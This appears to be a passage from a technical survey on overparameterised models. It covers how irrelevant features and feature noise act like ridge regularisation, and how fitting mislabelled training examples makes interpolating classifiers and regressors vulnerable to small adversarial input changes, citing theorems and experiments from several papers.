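| 90 | 110 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 910 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.69 |

With 90 true features, adding eight irrelevant ones raises the parameter error from 1 to 9, because p moves closer to the error peak at p = n. Beyond the peak, the error falls to a minimum of about 0.37 near p_F = 60, then climbs back towards 1, the error from setting every weight to zero. With 10 true features, adding irrelevant ones never lowers the error.

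The two models differ in how stable they were before the irrelevant features were added. Label noise disturbs the fitted weights most along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. If the squared inputs along a direction sum to L over the training set, label noise with variance σ² adds about σ²/L to the squared error of the weights along that direction. For independent Gaussian features, the smallest nonzero L is roughly (√n − √p)², where n is the number of examples and p the number of features. With 100 examples and 90 features, this is only 0.26, so noise along that one direction adds about 0.4 to the squared error. Adding 110 irrelevant features raises the smallest L to about 17. With only 10 true features, the smallest L starts at about 47, and adding 110 irrelevant features lowers it to about 0.9.

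Hellkvist and colleagues proved that, above p = n, the parameter error always approaches its limit from below, so some finite number of irrelevant features is always better than a very large number. They also gave a condition under which infinitely many irrelevant features are better than none. If no true features are missing and p_S is at most n, the condition is p_S(1 + σ²/‖β_S‖²) > n − 1. The model with 90 true features is exactly on the borderline, since 90 × 1.1 = 99. Because infinitely many irrelevant features reduce every weight to zero, the condition only identifies models that were already worse than one with all its weights set to zero.

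Simulations of prediction error show a similar dependence on the size of the true model. In *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, Ullah and Welsh (2024) used 50 training examples and added irrelevant features to models with 25, 50 or 75 true features. With 25 true features, a model with fewer parameters than examples predicted best. With 50, the correct model was exactly at the error peak, and the best model was likely to be one with irrelevant features beyond the peak. With 75, the lowest error also came after the peak, but the model was still gaining true features when its parameters began to outnumber the examples, so irrelevant features do not explain the whole drop in error.

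### Irrelevant features as a ridge penalty

The minimum-norm fit depends on the training inputs only through the n × n table of their pairwise inner products. Ridge regression adds λ to each diagonal entry of this table. Irrelevant features with variance 1 add about p_F to each diagonal entry and, if p_F is much larger than n, much smaller random values to the other entries. A large number of irrelevant features therefore affects the true weights in nearly the same way as a ridge penalty of λ = p_F.

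Hellkvist and colleagues showed that without irrelevant features, the best penalty is

λ = p_S·τ²/‖β_S‖².

For the model with 90 true features, this is 9, while the 910 irrelevant features act like a penalty of about 910 and shrink the true weights to about a tenth of their correct values on average. Losing nine-tenths of a weight produces a squared error equal to 81% of the weight's squared length, which accounts for almost all of the parameter error of 0.82.

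An explicit penalty of 9 gives a lower parameter error than adding any number of these irrelevant features. A standard approximation for large random matrices gives an error of about 0.23 with this penalty, compared with 0.37 for the best number of irrelevant features. For the model with 10 true features, the best penalty is 1, and it hardly changes the error of 0.011 because that model has little instability to remove.

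In a follow-up, *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features*, Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén (2022) studied explicit penalties and irrelevant features together. They proved an upper bound on prediction error that holds with high probability over the training data. Near p = n, the bound is very large unless λ is big enough or additional irrelevant features move p away from n. With a large enough λ, the bound is small whether or not the model has irrelevant features.

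Their simulations support this. They used 200 examples and 200 true features, of which the model included 100 and left out 100. With no penalty or a small one, prediction error was lowest with more than 1,000 irrelevant features. With a sufficiently large penalty, it was lowest with the fewest irrelevant features, so adding more no longer helped.

The benefit was also limited, because even with 10,000 irrelevant features the model did slightly worse than predicting zero for every input. In those simulations, the included and missing features each had a signal of 100, and σ² was also 100. The effective noise τ² was therefore 200, twice the usable signal. Without a penalty, the exact formula gives an excess prediction error of 302 with no irrelevant features, 226 with 1,000 and 202 with 10,000, compared with 200 for predicting zero. The irrelevant features lowered the error only by shrinking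 a bad model's predictions towards zero. The best explicit penalty, λ = 200, would have reduced the error to about 156 without any irrelevant features.

Irrelevant features can mislead people about why a larger model works better. Hellkvist and colleagues predicted a blood marker of liver injury in 64 rats from up to 3,116 gene measurements, training on 54 rats at a time. Test error was lowest when the model used far more than 54 genes. The added genes may carry information or may only stabilise the fit, and the fall in error does not show which.

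Training data can also contain irrelevant examples. Ullah and Welsh added m examples with random inputs and a label of zero, which again shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty of about m would. If m is large, the weights become too small, and the best additional penalty can be negative, which makes them larger. A negative penalty can also be best for some overparameterised models without such examples. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments by Kobak and colleagues in which this happens on real data.

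### Good parameters with bad predictions

The weights on the irrelevant features also add to prediction error, because their correct values are zero but their fitted values are not, and on new inputs they multiply random numbers. Hellkvist and colleagues found that above p = n, the excess prediction error follows the earlier formula for the minimum-norm fit, with τ² in place of σ², ‖β_S‖² in place of ‖β‖² and an extra ‖β_M‖² for the missing features. The excess error therefore depends on p but not on how many of the included features are irrelevant. It is the sum of the error in the true weights and the error in the irrelevant ones.

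In the last row of the table, with 10 true and 110 irrelevant features, the parameter error is only 0.084, but the excess prediction error is 0.69. Almost nine-tenths of this prediction error comes from weights that should be zero.

Adding irrelevant features can bring the learned weights closer to the true ones while making predictions worse. One of the 2022 simulations used n = 200, 90 included features, 10 missing ones and σ² = 100, with an average squared weight of 1. Without irrelevant features, the parameter error and the excess prediction error are both about 101, slightly worse than the 100 from setting every weight to zero. With 400 irrelevant features, the formulas give a parameter error of 60 and an excess prediction error of 139. Deleting the irrelevant features after training, without refitting the other weights, would lower the excess prediction error to 60.

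Deleting irrelevant features after training is close to what ridge regression does. Ridge regression is equivalent to a minimum-norm fit with one extra feature for each training example. Each extra feature equals √λ on its own example and zero on every other input, so it absorbs noise during training but has no effect on predictions for new inputs. Real irrelevant features also vary across new inputs, so a model that keeps them resembles ridge regression more closely in its parameters than in its predictions.

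This also explains two results that seem to conflict. In a simulation of parameter error with 200 examples and 100 true features, Hellkvist and colleagues found that the best λ fell from 100 with no irrelevant features to about zero with 500. In the follow-up, they found that the best λ for prediction error rose with the number of irrelevant features. Irrelevant features already shrink the parameter estimates more than enough, but their own weights add error to predictions, and a larger penalty is needed to keep those weights small. With independent features of equal variance, the best penalty for prediction is pτ²/‖β_S‖², which grows in proportion to p.

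### The variance of irrelevant features

So far, every irrelevant feature has had variance 1. Below p = n, their variance makes no difference, because rescaling a feature doesn't change the predictions of least squares. Above p = n, it matters a great deal, because a large number of irrelevant features, each with variance v, act like a ridge penalty of λ = p_F·v, their total variance.

The best ridge penalty for the model with 90 true features was 9. Nine irrelevant features with variance 1 have a total variance of 9, but adding them brings p to 99, where the expected error is infinite. Adding nine thousand features with variance 0.001 instead gives the same total variance and a fit close to the best ridge fit, because these features act like the many weak directions that make overfitting benign. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) reports that as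 more pure-noise features of suitably tuned variance are added, performance approaches that of optimally tuned ridge regression on the strong features alone.

Such features rarely occur by accident. Ullah and Welsh object that an analyst has to construct them, and that the common practice of rescaling every feature to variance 1 would undo this. After rescaling, 9,000 irrelevant features act like a penalty of about 9,000 and shrink the weights on the relevant features almost to zero.

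Total variance also matters when training does not interpolate the data. Chen and colleagues studied gradient descent that uses each example once. Each step adds a multiple of one input to the weights, so inputs with larger norms add more random variation. Redundant features affect their upper bound on the error only through the features' total variance, even if some duplicate true features. If this total stays bounded as p grows, so does the bound on the error, but if it grows with p, the model may overfit.

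A 2021 experiment with five true features and 500 training steps tested how the scale of redundant features affects test error. When the jth redundant feature had variance 1/j², the total variance of the redundant features stayed below 1.65, and the test error remained stable as more were added. When every redundant feature had variance 1, the error grew as more were added. The number of irrelevant features is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do unless their scale is also known.

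### Noise in the features

A true feature can be noisy, as when a sensor misreads a temperature. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026), which compares training methods for neural networks, treats corrupted labels, noisy observations of a true factor and added irrelevant inputs as three separate interventions. In linear models, however, noisy observations and irrelevant inputs have much the same effect because both shrink the weights.

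The simplest case is noise that someone adds on purpose and draws afresh each time the model sees an example. If every feature receives independent noise of variance ω², the average squared error on an example becomes

(y − w·x)² + ω²‖w‖².

The noise increases the loss more for longer weight vectors because it changes their outputs more. Summed over n examples, the added loss is a ridge penalty with λ = nω², where ω² is the noise variance. Ullah and Welsh trace this result to work by Webb and Bishop in the mid-1990s. In the case with 90 true features, noise with variance 0.09 would give the best penalty, λ = 9.

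Noise that is already in the data does not change between training steps, but it can have a similar effect if p is much larger than n. Each example's noise vector then has a squared length of about pω² and is nearly perpendicular to the others, so the noise adds about pω² to the diagonal of the table of inner products. These vectors can absorb wrong labels, as the weak directions do in benign overfitting.

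Li, Su and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features*, analysed this effect in the random features model. Without feature noise, the variances of the weak directions usually decay too fast for benign overfitting. Noise raises them all by the same amount, so they no longer decay to zero relative to one another. The excess error can then vanish as n grows, under conditions on the noise and on the width p:

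- The total feature noise, pω², must fall as p grows, or the bound on the lost signal does not go to zero. It must fall slowly enough to keep the weak directions nearly equal.
- The width must be large enough for the random features to approximate the underlying kernel, but much smaller than n². The bound on the error from label noise is proportional to σ²p/n².

For n = 10,000, a network with a million random features is well within the upper limit on width, which is on the order of 100 million. The proof assumes that some combination of the noisy features reproduces the true function exactly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for small models. Their theorem supports the conclusion that feature noise can be enough to produce benign overfitting in these models, which is narrower than their claim that feature noise is the reason for it.

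A random network layer can produce a similar effect from clean inputs. Montanari and colleagues split the output of each random unit into a part linear in the input and a nonlinear remainder uncorrelated with it. When the true rule is linear, the remainder acts like feature noise. They conjectured that replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise leaves the test error of large networks unchanged, and their simulations supported this. In this model, the test error fell steadily as the network became wider. In the infinite-width limit, the classifier became equivalent to a linear one with a "soft margin", which tolerates some training examples on the wrong side of the boundary. Although the wide network fits every label, its linear part therefore behaves as if it were regularised.

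Networks whose first layer is also trained can respond differently. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* describes a task with many irrelevant inputs. Several training methods fail on this task in the same way, but the failure is recoverable. A second task combines irrelevant inputs with other difficulties, and removing those inputs does not by itself restore good performance.

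## Mislabelled examples and attacks on nearby inputs

Nikolaou (2026) proved in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that all classifiers that interpolate data from the same distribution store the same amount of label noise. They differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs, and ordinary test error measures only this effect. An attacker who can alter each input slightly can also trigger the errors stored at the training points.

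### The covering argument

Suppose a training photograph of a duck is labelled "landbird" and the model fits that label. The model then misclassifies that photograph. An attacker who can move inputs by a distance of up to r can also make the model misclassify any waterbird photograph within r of the mislabelled one, by moving it onto that point. Each mislabelled example that the model fits therefore makes a ball of radius r around that example vulnerable.

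With more data at the same noise rate, there are more balls around mislabelled training points. In the proof by Karhadkar and colleagues, each region of error shrinks as the data grow, so the total stays constant. Here the attacker sets the radius, so the balls don't shrink, and the vulnerable share of the inputs grows until they cover much of the distribution. This happens even if the classifier is wrong only at its mislabelled training points, in which case its ordinary test error is zero if the inputs are continuously distributed.

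Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, turned this argument into a theorem. It applies if someone can find K balls of radius r/2 that satisfy two assumptions:

- Together the balls contain a share c₁ of all inputs, and each ball contains at least c₂/K.
- All inputs within a ball have the same correct label.

If each training label flips with probability η and n is at least (K/(ηc₂))·ln(K/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the data has an adversarial risk of at least c₁. With this many examples, each of the K balls of radius r/2 is likely to contain a mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most r apart, so an attack can move any input in the ball to the mislabelled example, which the classifier has fitted. For 100 balls that share all the inputs equally, with η = δ = 0.05, about 15,200 examples are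 enough to make every input vulnerable with probability at least 95%.

In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) doubt that real image datasets satisfy both of these strong assumptions. They found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are not much farther apart than images from the same class, so balls that contain many images of one class and none of another may not exist.

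### A bound without the two assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal proved a version that needs neither assumption. Let N be the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that together contain all possible inputs. For two classes, if

n ≥ (8N/η)·ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. With N = 100 and η = δ = 0.05, this requires about 133,000 examples. The proof takes four steps:

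1. One of the two classes contains at least half of all inputs. Almost certainly, at least a quarter of the training examples, about 33,000, belong to it.
2. At most 100 balls cover this class. Discard every ball that contains less than 1/200 of the class. The discarded balls contain less than half of the class between them, so the others contain at least half.
3. A training example from this class falls in a given remaining ball and has a wrong label with probability at least 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The chance that none of the 33,000 examples does so is also about 0.00025. The chance that any of the remaining balls lacks a wrong label is therefore at most 2.5%.
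4. If every remaining ball contains a mislabelled example from the class, each member of the class in those balls is within r of one. At least half of the class is then vulnerable, which is at least a quarter of all inputs.

If we discard the thin balls, we no longer need every ball to contain a minimum share. We also don't need each ball to have a single correct label, as long as we work within one class.

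The theorem also applies to any part of the input space. For a region that contains a share s of the inputs, the guaranteed risk is s/4, the required n is 1/s times as large, and N counts only the balls that cover the region. If 20% of inputs fall in a cluster so tight that one ball covers it, about 3,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%. Dense clusters become vulnerable with far fewer training examples than the rest of the distribution.

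### Experiments with injected noise

In 2020, Sanyal and colleagues tested the argument on a task they called toy-MNIST. They picked one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of one or the other. They then flipped a share η of the labels and trained a network with four layers. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 64/255 of the full brightness range. The result depended on the variance of the pixel noise:

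- With variance 0.1, the examples of each class were so similar that the network could not fit the wrong labels. Training error was high, but both test error and adversarial error stayed low.
- With variance 0.3, both errors were zero as long as η was low and the network did not fit the wrong labels. At higher η it began to memorise them. Test error remained very low, while adversarial error rose rapidly.
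- With variance 0.5, the network fitted every label. Test error rose with η, and adversarial error rose more.

In this task, wrong labels made the network vulnerable only when it fitted them. Networks examined early in training, before they had fitted them, were much less vulnerable. In the last hidden layer, most of the successful attacks also lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the covering argument predicts.

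Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and, with three standard networks, on CIFAR-10. As they randomised more labels, adversarial error rose sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. For DenseNet121, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Paleka and Sanyal reported an adversarial error of 80% at r = 0.004 with 10% of the labels randomised.

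### The gap between theory and experiment

The theorem cannot account for these results, which appear with only 50,000 images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the covering balls are cubes with sides of 0.2. Five fit along each dimension, so covering the whole space takes 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate the required sample at 10^784. No dataset could be as large as either number.

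Real images fill only a tiny part of this space, so their covering number N could be far smaller. Paleka and Sanyal tested this possibility on the DenseNet121 results. If images varied along only k dimensions, N would be proportional to (1/r)^k, and the same adversarial error should occur whenever η·r^k is the same. The network reached 80% adversarial error at r = 0.004 with 10% random labels and at r = 0.001 with 70%. Equating η·r^k for these two cases gives 4^k = 7, so k is about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs. The comparison is rough, partly because a network that fits 70% random labels makes many errors even without an attack.

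The bound is nearly the best possible without assumptions about the learner or the data, so a better proof would not close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal showed this with inputs distributed uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. The correct label is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Their classifier follows this rule everywhere except at the training points, where it returns the training label.

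In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are almost always about 1.4 apart, so an attacker with r below 1/4 almost never finds a mislabelled training point within distance r. Points near the class boundary are also very rare. With 1.01^d training examples and any noise rate below 1, the adversarial risk approaches zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The task is artificial, since nearly every point belongs to class 0, but this example rules out any general guarantee whose sample size grows only as a power of d.

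Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a more damaging way than this classifier does. Paleka and Sanyal suggest how with an example in which all inputs lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier fits a wrong label with an infinitely thin sliver at the mislabelled point, so only inputs within r of it along the line are vulnerable. Another uses a T-shaped region, with a thin stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Both classifiers make the same predictions on the line, but an attacker can push every input beneath the bar up into it.

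A small network trained on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped, showed a similar pattern. The third coordinate hardly varied in the data. In all three runs, changing that coordinate by 0.04 was enough to change the predicted class almost anywhere, while balls of the same radius around the mislabelled points covered far less of the space. Benign overfitting in linear models has a related weakness, because an attacker can move an input along the low-variance directions that the model uses to fit the wrong labels.

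Results on one tiny dataset do not show that large image networks behave this way. Paleka and Sanyal conjectured, but did not prove, that for networks with one hidden layer, a sample size only polynomial in the width and input dimension guarantees vulnerability.

### The same effect in regression

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved a counterpart for numerical labels that holds for every interpolating method. If the label noise is Gaussian, interpolation adds a term to the worst-case adversarial risk. Up to constant factors, this term is the expected largest squared label error among the training points within r of a new input. When n·r^d is small, the term is about n·r^d, which is roughly the chance that any training point lies within r of the input. Once n·r^d reaches a constant, the term no longer goes to zero, and it then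 grows like the logarithm of n·r^d. They call this the "curse of sample size", because more data makes an interpolating model less robust at a fixed r.

Their simulations used 80 training examples, each with a single input between −2 and 2. The true function was x³ − x, and the noise had variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error on new inputs.

| Method | Fit to the noisy labels | Error with no attack | Error with r = 0.05 |
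|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over them | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same curve, changed only at the 80 training points | Within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with weights that become infinite at the training points | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two curves differ at only 80 points, so their ordinary errors are equal. Under attack, those points triple the error.

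Peng and Yang conclude that networks that interpolate noisy data are fundamentally incapable of robustness. Their theory supports this for inputs with few dimensions. The added error persists only if the attack size r is at least about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.0001 with one dimension and 0.4 with ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, the threshold is about 0.997, far larger than any attack that leaves an image recognisable. The vulnerability of image classifiers again depends on how networks fit wrong labels between the training points, which this theory does not describe.

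### Random flips, chosen flips and human mistakes

An adversary who wants to make a model vulnerable would place mislabelled points so that the balls of radius r around them cover as many inputs as possible. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random label flips are nearly as harmful. They compared uniform label noise at rate η with an adversary who may add ηn mislabelled points anywhere among the possible inputs. If the adversary can make a share A of inputs vulnerable at radius r, uniform noise makes at least A/2 vulnerable at radius 2r, given a dataset larger by a factor of order log n. Random errors land in the same dense regions that the adversary would choose, but it takes more of them to hit every region. The radius doubles because a random error that lands in one of the adversary's balls may be up to 2r from other inputs in that ball.

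The factor is large in practice. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples, η is 0.05 and the adversary's 500 points expose 80% of inputs. The theorem then requires about 230,000 examples, 11,500 of them with randomly flipped labels, to guarantee with 95% confidence that 40% of inputs are exposed.

Human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than random flips at the same rate. Wei and colleagues had collected workers' labels for CIFAR-10, and about 9% of the majority votes are wrong. In 2022, Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate these votes, and trained others on labels with uniform noise at the same rate and on the original labels. The network that fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, while uniform noise made networks clearly more vulnerable. Human labels were also less harmful than uniform noise on CIFAR-100, where about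 40% of the human labels were wrong.

They attribute this to people mislabelling unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all photographs belong to 10 common kinds and half to a million rare kinds, and that only photographs of the same kind lie within r of one another. A dataset of 10,000 photographs with 5% wrong labels has 500 errors. If the errors are random, each common kind has about 25, and at least half of all new photographs are vulnerable. If all 500 are in rare kinds, a classifier that is right everywhere else is vulnerable on at most 0.025% of new photographs. Paleka and Sanyal proved a general result of this type for data with a long tail of rare groups.

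They also measured how unusual the mislabelled images are. An image's memorisation score is how much less likely a model is to classify it correctly when the image is left out of training. CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled had higher scores on average than other images in their class. This supports the explanation but does not rule out others. For example, people tend to confuse similar classes, and a network may need to distort its predictions less to fit such a mistake than to fit a frog labelled as a truck.

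### Adversarial training and labels it does not fit

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary training fitted all of them, while adversarial training and a related method, TRADES, fitted none. Adversarial training attacks the training inputs at every step and trains the model on the altered versions.

They then randomised 15% of the MNIST labels. An ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 were mislabelled. But randomising 15% of 50,000 to 60,000 labels produces about 7,000 to 8,000 wrong ones, so the adversarially trained network still fitted at least 85% of the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues that also found that adversarial training avoids memorising label noise.

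Stronger training attacks also raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The attack sizes are Euclidean distances:

| Size of training attack | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 14.0% |

Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this increase to correctly labelled but unusual images. The only training example of a rare kind of cat looks much like a mislabelled dog, and adversarial training tends to fit neither. The model then misclassifies any similar cat in the test set. In line with this, the training images that adversarially trained models misclassified had higher memorisation scores than average, and the test images they misclassified depended more than usual on individual training images.

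### Representations that cannot fit the noise

Correcting the labels does not make a network robust, because networks trained on clean data are vulnerable too. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the way a model represents its inputs is a second cause of this vulnerability, and they constructed an example in which the representation determines whether the model can fit noise.

The inputs are numbers on a line, each within 1/4 of a whole number. The correct label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. For example, the label might be 1 if exactly one of the first and third digits from the right is 1, and 0 otherwise. Every input near 3 (011 in binary) then has the label 1, and every input near 5 (101) has the label 0. The learner does not know which digits matter, and a share η of the training labels is wrong.

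One learner rounds each input to the nearest whole number and looks for a parity rule, which labels a number by whether the count of 1s among certain binary digits is odd. It gives all inputs near 3 the same label, so it cannot fit a wrong label there if most of the labels there are correct. A majority vote near each whole number recovers the correct labels, and simple algebra then finds a rule that matches them. With enough data, this learner has some training error but no test error. It is also fully robust to any r below 1/4, because moving an input by less than 1/4 does not change the nearest whole number.

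Another learner represents the same data as a set of intervals on the line and can fit each wrong label by adding or removing a single point. Its training error is zero, and its test error is also zero because a new input almost never falls exactly on one of those points. But for any r above zero, with enough data, every set of intervals that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least 10%.

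The actual risk can be much higher. Suppose the inputs lie near 10 whole numbers and cover a total length of 5. With 5,000 examples and η = 0.1, there are about 100 mislabelled examples per unit of length. At r = 0.01, an attacker can reach two of them on average, and about 86% of inputs are vulnerable.

The parity learner succeeds because its designer knew to round the inputs, and the example does not show how a network could discover such a representation. Sanyal and colleagues also gave an example without label noise, in which any straight boundary that separates the classes perfectly is vulnerable but a staircase-shaped one is not. The straight boundary's guaranteed adversarial risk is only 0.05%, so this example shows little about the size of the effect.

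More direct evidence comes from training with finer labels, which may encourage a network to learn more informative features. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into broader categories. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the 100 classes and summed its outputs within each category. They trained another on the broad categories alone. The network trained on the finer labels had lower adversarial error at every attack strength they tested.

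## Fitting noise and sensitivity to small input changes

An attacker can move an input onto a mislabelled training example only if one is nearby, and in high dimensions there may be none. In high-dimensional linear regression, however, an attacker can exploit the fitted noise without moving the input near any training example. The weights that fit the noise are individually tiny, but the attacker can add up their effects.

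### Adversarial risk and the length of the weight vector

Suppose the true rule is β·x, the fitted model is w·x, and an attacker may add any vector of length up to r to a new input. Before the attack, the prediction is wrong by e = (w − β)·x. The most damaging change points along w or directly against it, and it increases the size of the error by r‖w‖. The squared error becomes (|e| + r‖w‖)². Averaged over new inputs, this gives

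excess error + r²‖w‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2(excess error + r²‖w‖²).

Hao and Zhang (2024) built their analysis in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* on these inequalities. Even the true rule has an adversarial risk of r²‖β‖², so what matters is how much longer the fitted weight vector is than β.

With n = 1,000 training examples and a million weak directions, each with variance 10⁻⁶, the weak part of every training input has a squared length of about 1, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To fit a label error εᵢ, the model adds εᵢ times the weak part of that input to its weights. Together, the 1,000 additions have a squared length of about 1,000σ², where σ² is the variance of the label errors. On a new input, each direction contributes its squared weight times 10⁻⁶, so the absorbed noise adds only about 0.001σ² to the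 test error. An attack of size 0.1 adds about 0.1² × 1,000σ² = 10σ².

The attack is the sum of about 0.3% of each training input, with the sign of that input's label error. Each term changes the prediction by about 0.003σ on average, and together they change it by about 3.2σ. A random change of the same length would add only about 0.00001σ² to the squared error, because it would be almost orthogonal to the noise weights.

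The harm depends on the total variance T of the weak directions. The next table shows results for different values of T, with n fixed at 1,000 and one added strong direction that has variance 1 and carries the whole signal.

| Total weak variance T | Share of signal lost | Noise in test error | Noise in squared norm | Added by an attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.002σ² | 1,000σ² | 10σ² |
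| 100 | 0.8% | 0.002σ² | 10σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.001σ² | σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.001σ² | 0.1σ² | 0.001σ² |

The test error from noise hardly changes, so the vulnerability cannot be detected from it. The weak directions must have little variance to preserve the signal, but the model then needs large weights on them to fit the noise. When T is small compared with n, the lost share of the signal is about (T/n)² and the squared norm is about σ²n/T. The signal loss therefore cannot go to zero without the squared norm going to infinity, although the second row shows that a small loss can occur with only mild vulnerability.

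### Diverging risk under benign overfitting

Hao and Zhang's first theorem generalises this. It assumes the conditions for benign overfitting, which Bartlett and colleagues expressed through effective ranks, and a noise variance σ² much larger than T/n. Under these assumptions, as n grows, the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero, but its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed attack size.

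The noise requirement is weak. If the strongest direction has a fixed variance, benign overfitting forces T/n to zero, so any constant σ² is large enough. The noise can even shrink as n grows. In one of the paper's examples, the variances fall almost like 1/i and σ² is n^(−1/4). T is then about √n, and the squared norm grows at least in proportion to n^(1/4). This lower bound grows slowly, increasing only tenfold with ten thousand times more data.

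Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the fit's adversarial risk stays bounded. The divergence therefore comes entirely from fitting noise.

### What a ridge penalty can repair

A penalty on the squared norm looks like the obvious remedy. Hao and Zhang's second theorem limits what it can achieve, under three further conditions: the variances of the directions fall slowly, the true weights also fall slowly from strong directions to weak ones, and the noise is not so large that it hides the signal. For every penalty λ > 0, the sum

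(excess error of the ridge fit)/(‖β‖² × excess error of the minimum-norm fit) + (adversarial risk of the ridge fit)/r²

then goes to infinity. If a penalty keeps the adversarial risk bounded, the excess error must become infinitely many times larger than it would be without the penalty.

The theorem rules out robustness at the fastest rate of learning, which is a weaker result than Hao and Zhang's summary that no penalty makes both risks small. It compares the ridge fit's error with another error that itself goes to zero. In the example with σ² = n^(−1/4), a penalty of about n^0.7 on the sum of squared errors removes the noise's contribution to the norm as n grows. The excess error still goes to zero, but more slowly than without the penalty.

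Even this drawback depends on the slow decay. In the first row of the table, where one strong direction carries the signal, a penalty of λ = 29 reduces the damage from the attack from 10σ² to about 0.01σ². It also halves the noise in the test error and loses less than 0.1% of the signal. The penalised model leaves about 97% of each label error unfitted. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that if the variances or the true weights fall quickly, a model that keeps only the important directions can be both accurate and robust, but say that practitioners seldom know where to set the cutoff. They add that the trade-off can vanish when ‖β‖ is very small, since shrinking the weights then adds little error.

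### Very wide networks

Hao and Zhang extended the first theorem to two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime a network is so wide that its weights hardly move from their random starting values during training. Its output is then nearly linear in the weight changes, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest total change. The excess error goes to zero and the adversarial risk goes to infinity, much as in linear regression.

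The theorem requires the input dimension d to be much larger than n, and the width to be much larger than d². The variances must also fall slowly, σ² must stay constant, and small weight changes must be able to represent the true function. In one of the examples d is n², so a training set of 1,000 would need inputs with a million dimensions and a network with well over 10¹² hidden units. The lower bound on adversarial risk in that example grows like n^(1/5), so doubling it takes 32 times as much data. The theorem shows that a nonlinear network can have the same weakness, but it does not cover practical networks, whose first layers change a great deal in training.

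### The law of robustness

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier one, which linked robustness to size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible change in a function's output per unit of distance between inputs. For a linear model, L is ‖w‖. They proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε, then, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

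L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p).

A model with about n parameters can fit n noisy training points in d dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. To fit the noise with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with d, the model needs about nd parameters.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an exact fit to random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, the output of a smooth function is close to its average for nearly all inputs, so it cannot often be near both +1 and −1. One of the two values occurs with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
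2. About half of the labels have that value, so the probability that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The first step requires isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions of the inputs concentrate around their averages. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The proof also requires parameters of limited size. It requires a positive noise level too, because without noise the true rule might itself fit the data exactly and be smooth.

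For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. If the formula applied to photographs with all constants set to 1, the 1.65-million-parameter network that fitted random labels in 2016 would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10. If photographs vary along only 30 dimensions, the same formula gives a value below 1 and hardly restricts the network. Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate for MNIST, which they called highly speculative. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, while in earlier experiments robust accuracy had jumped at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept improving up to about 3 × 10⁶.

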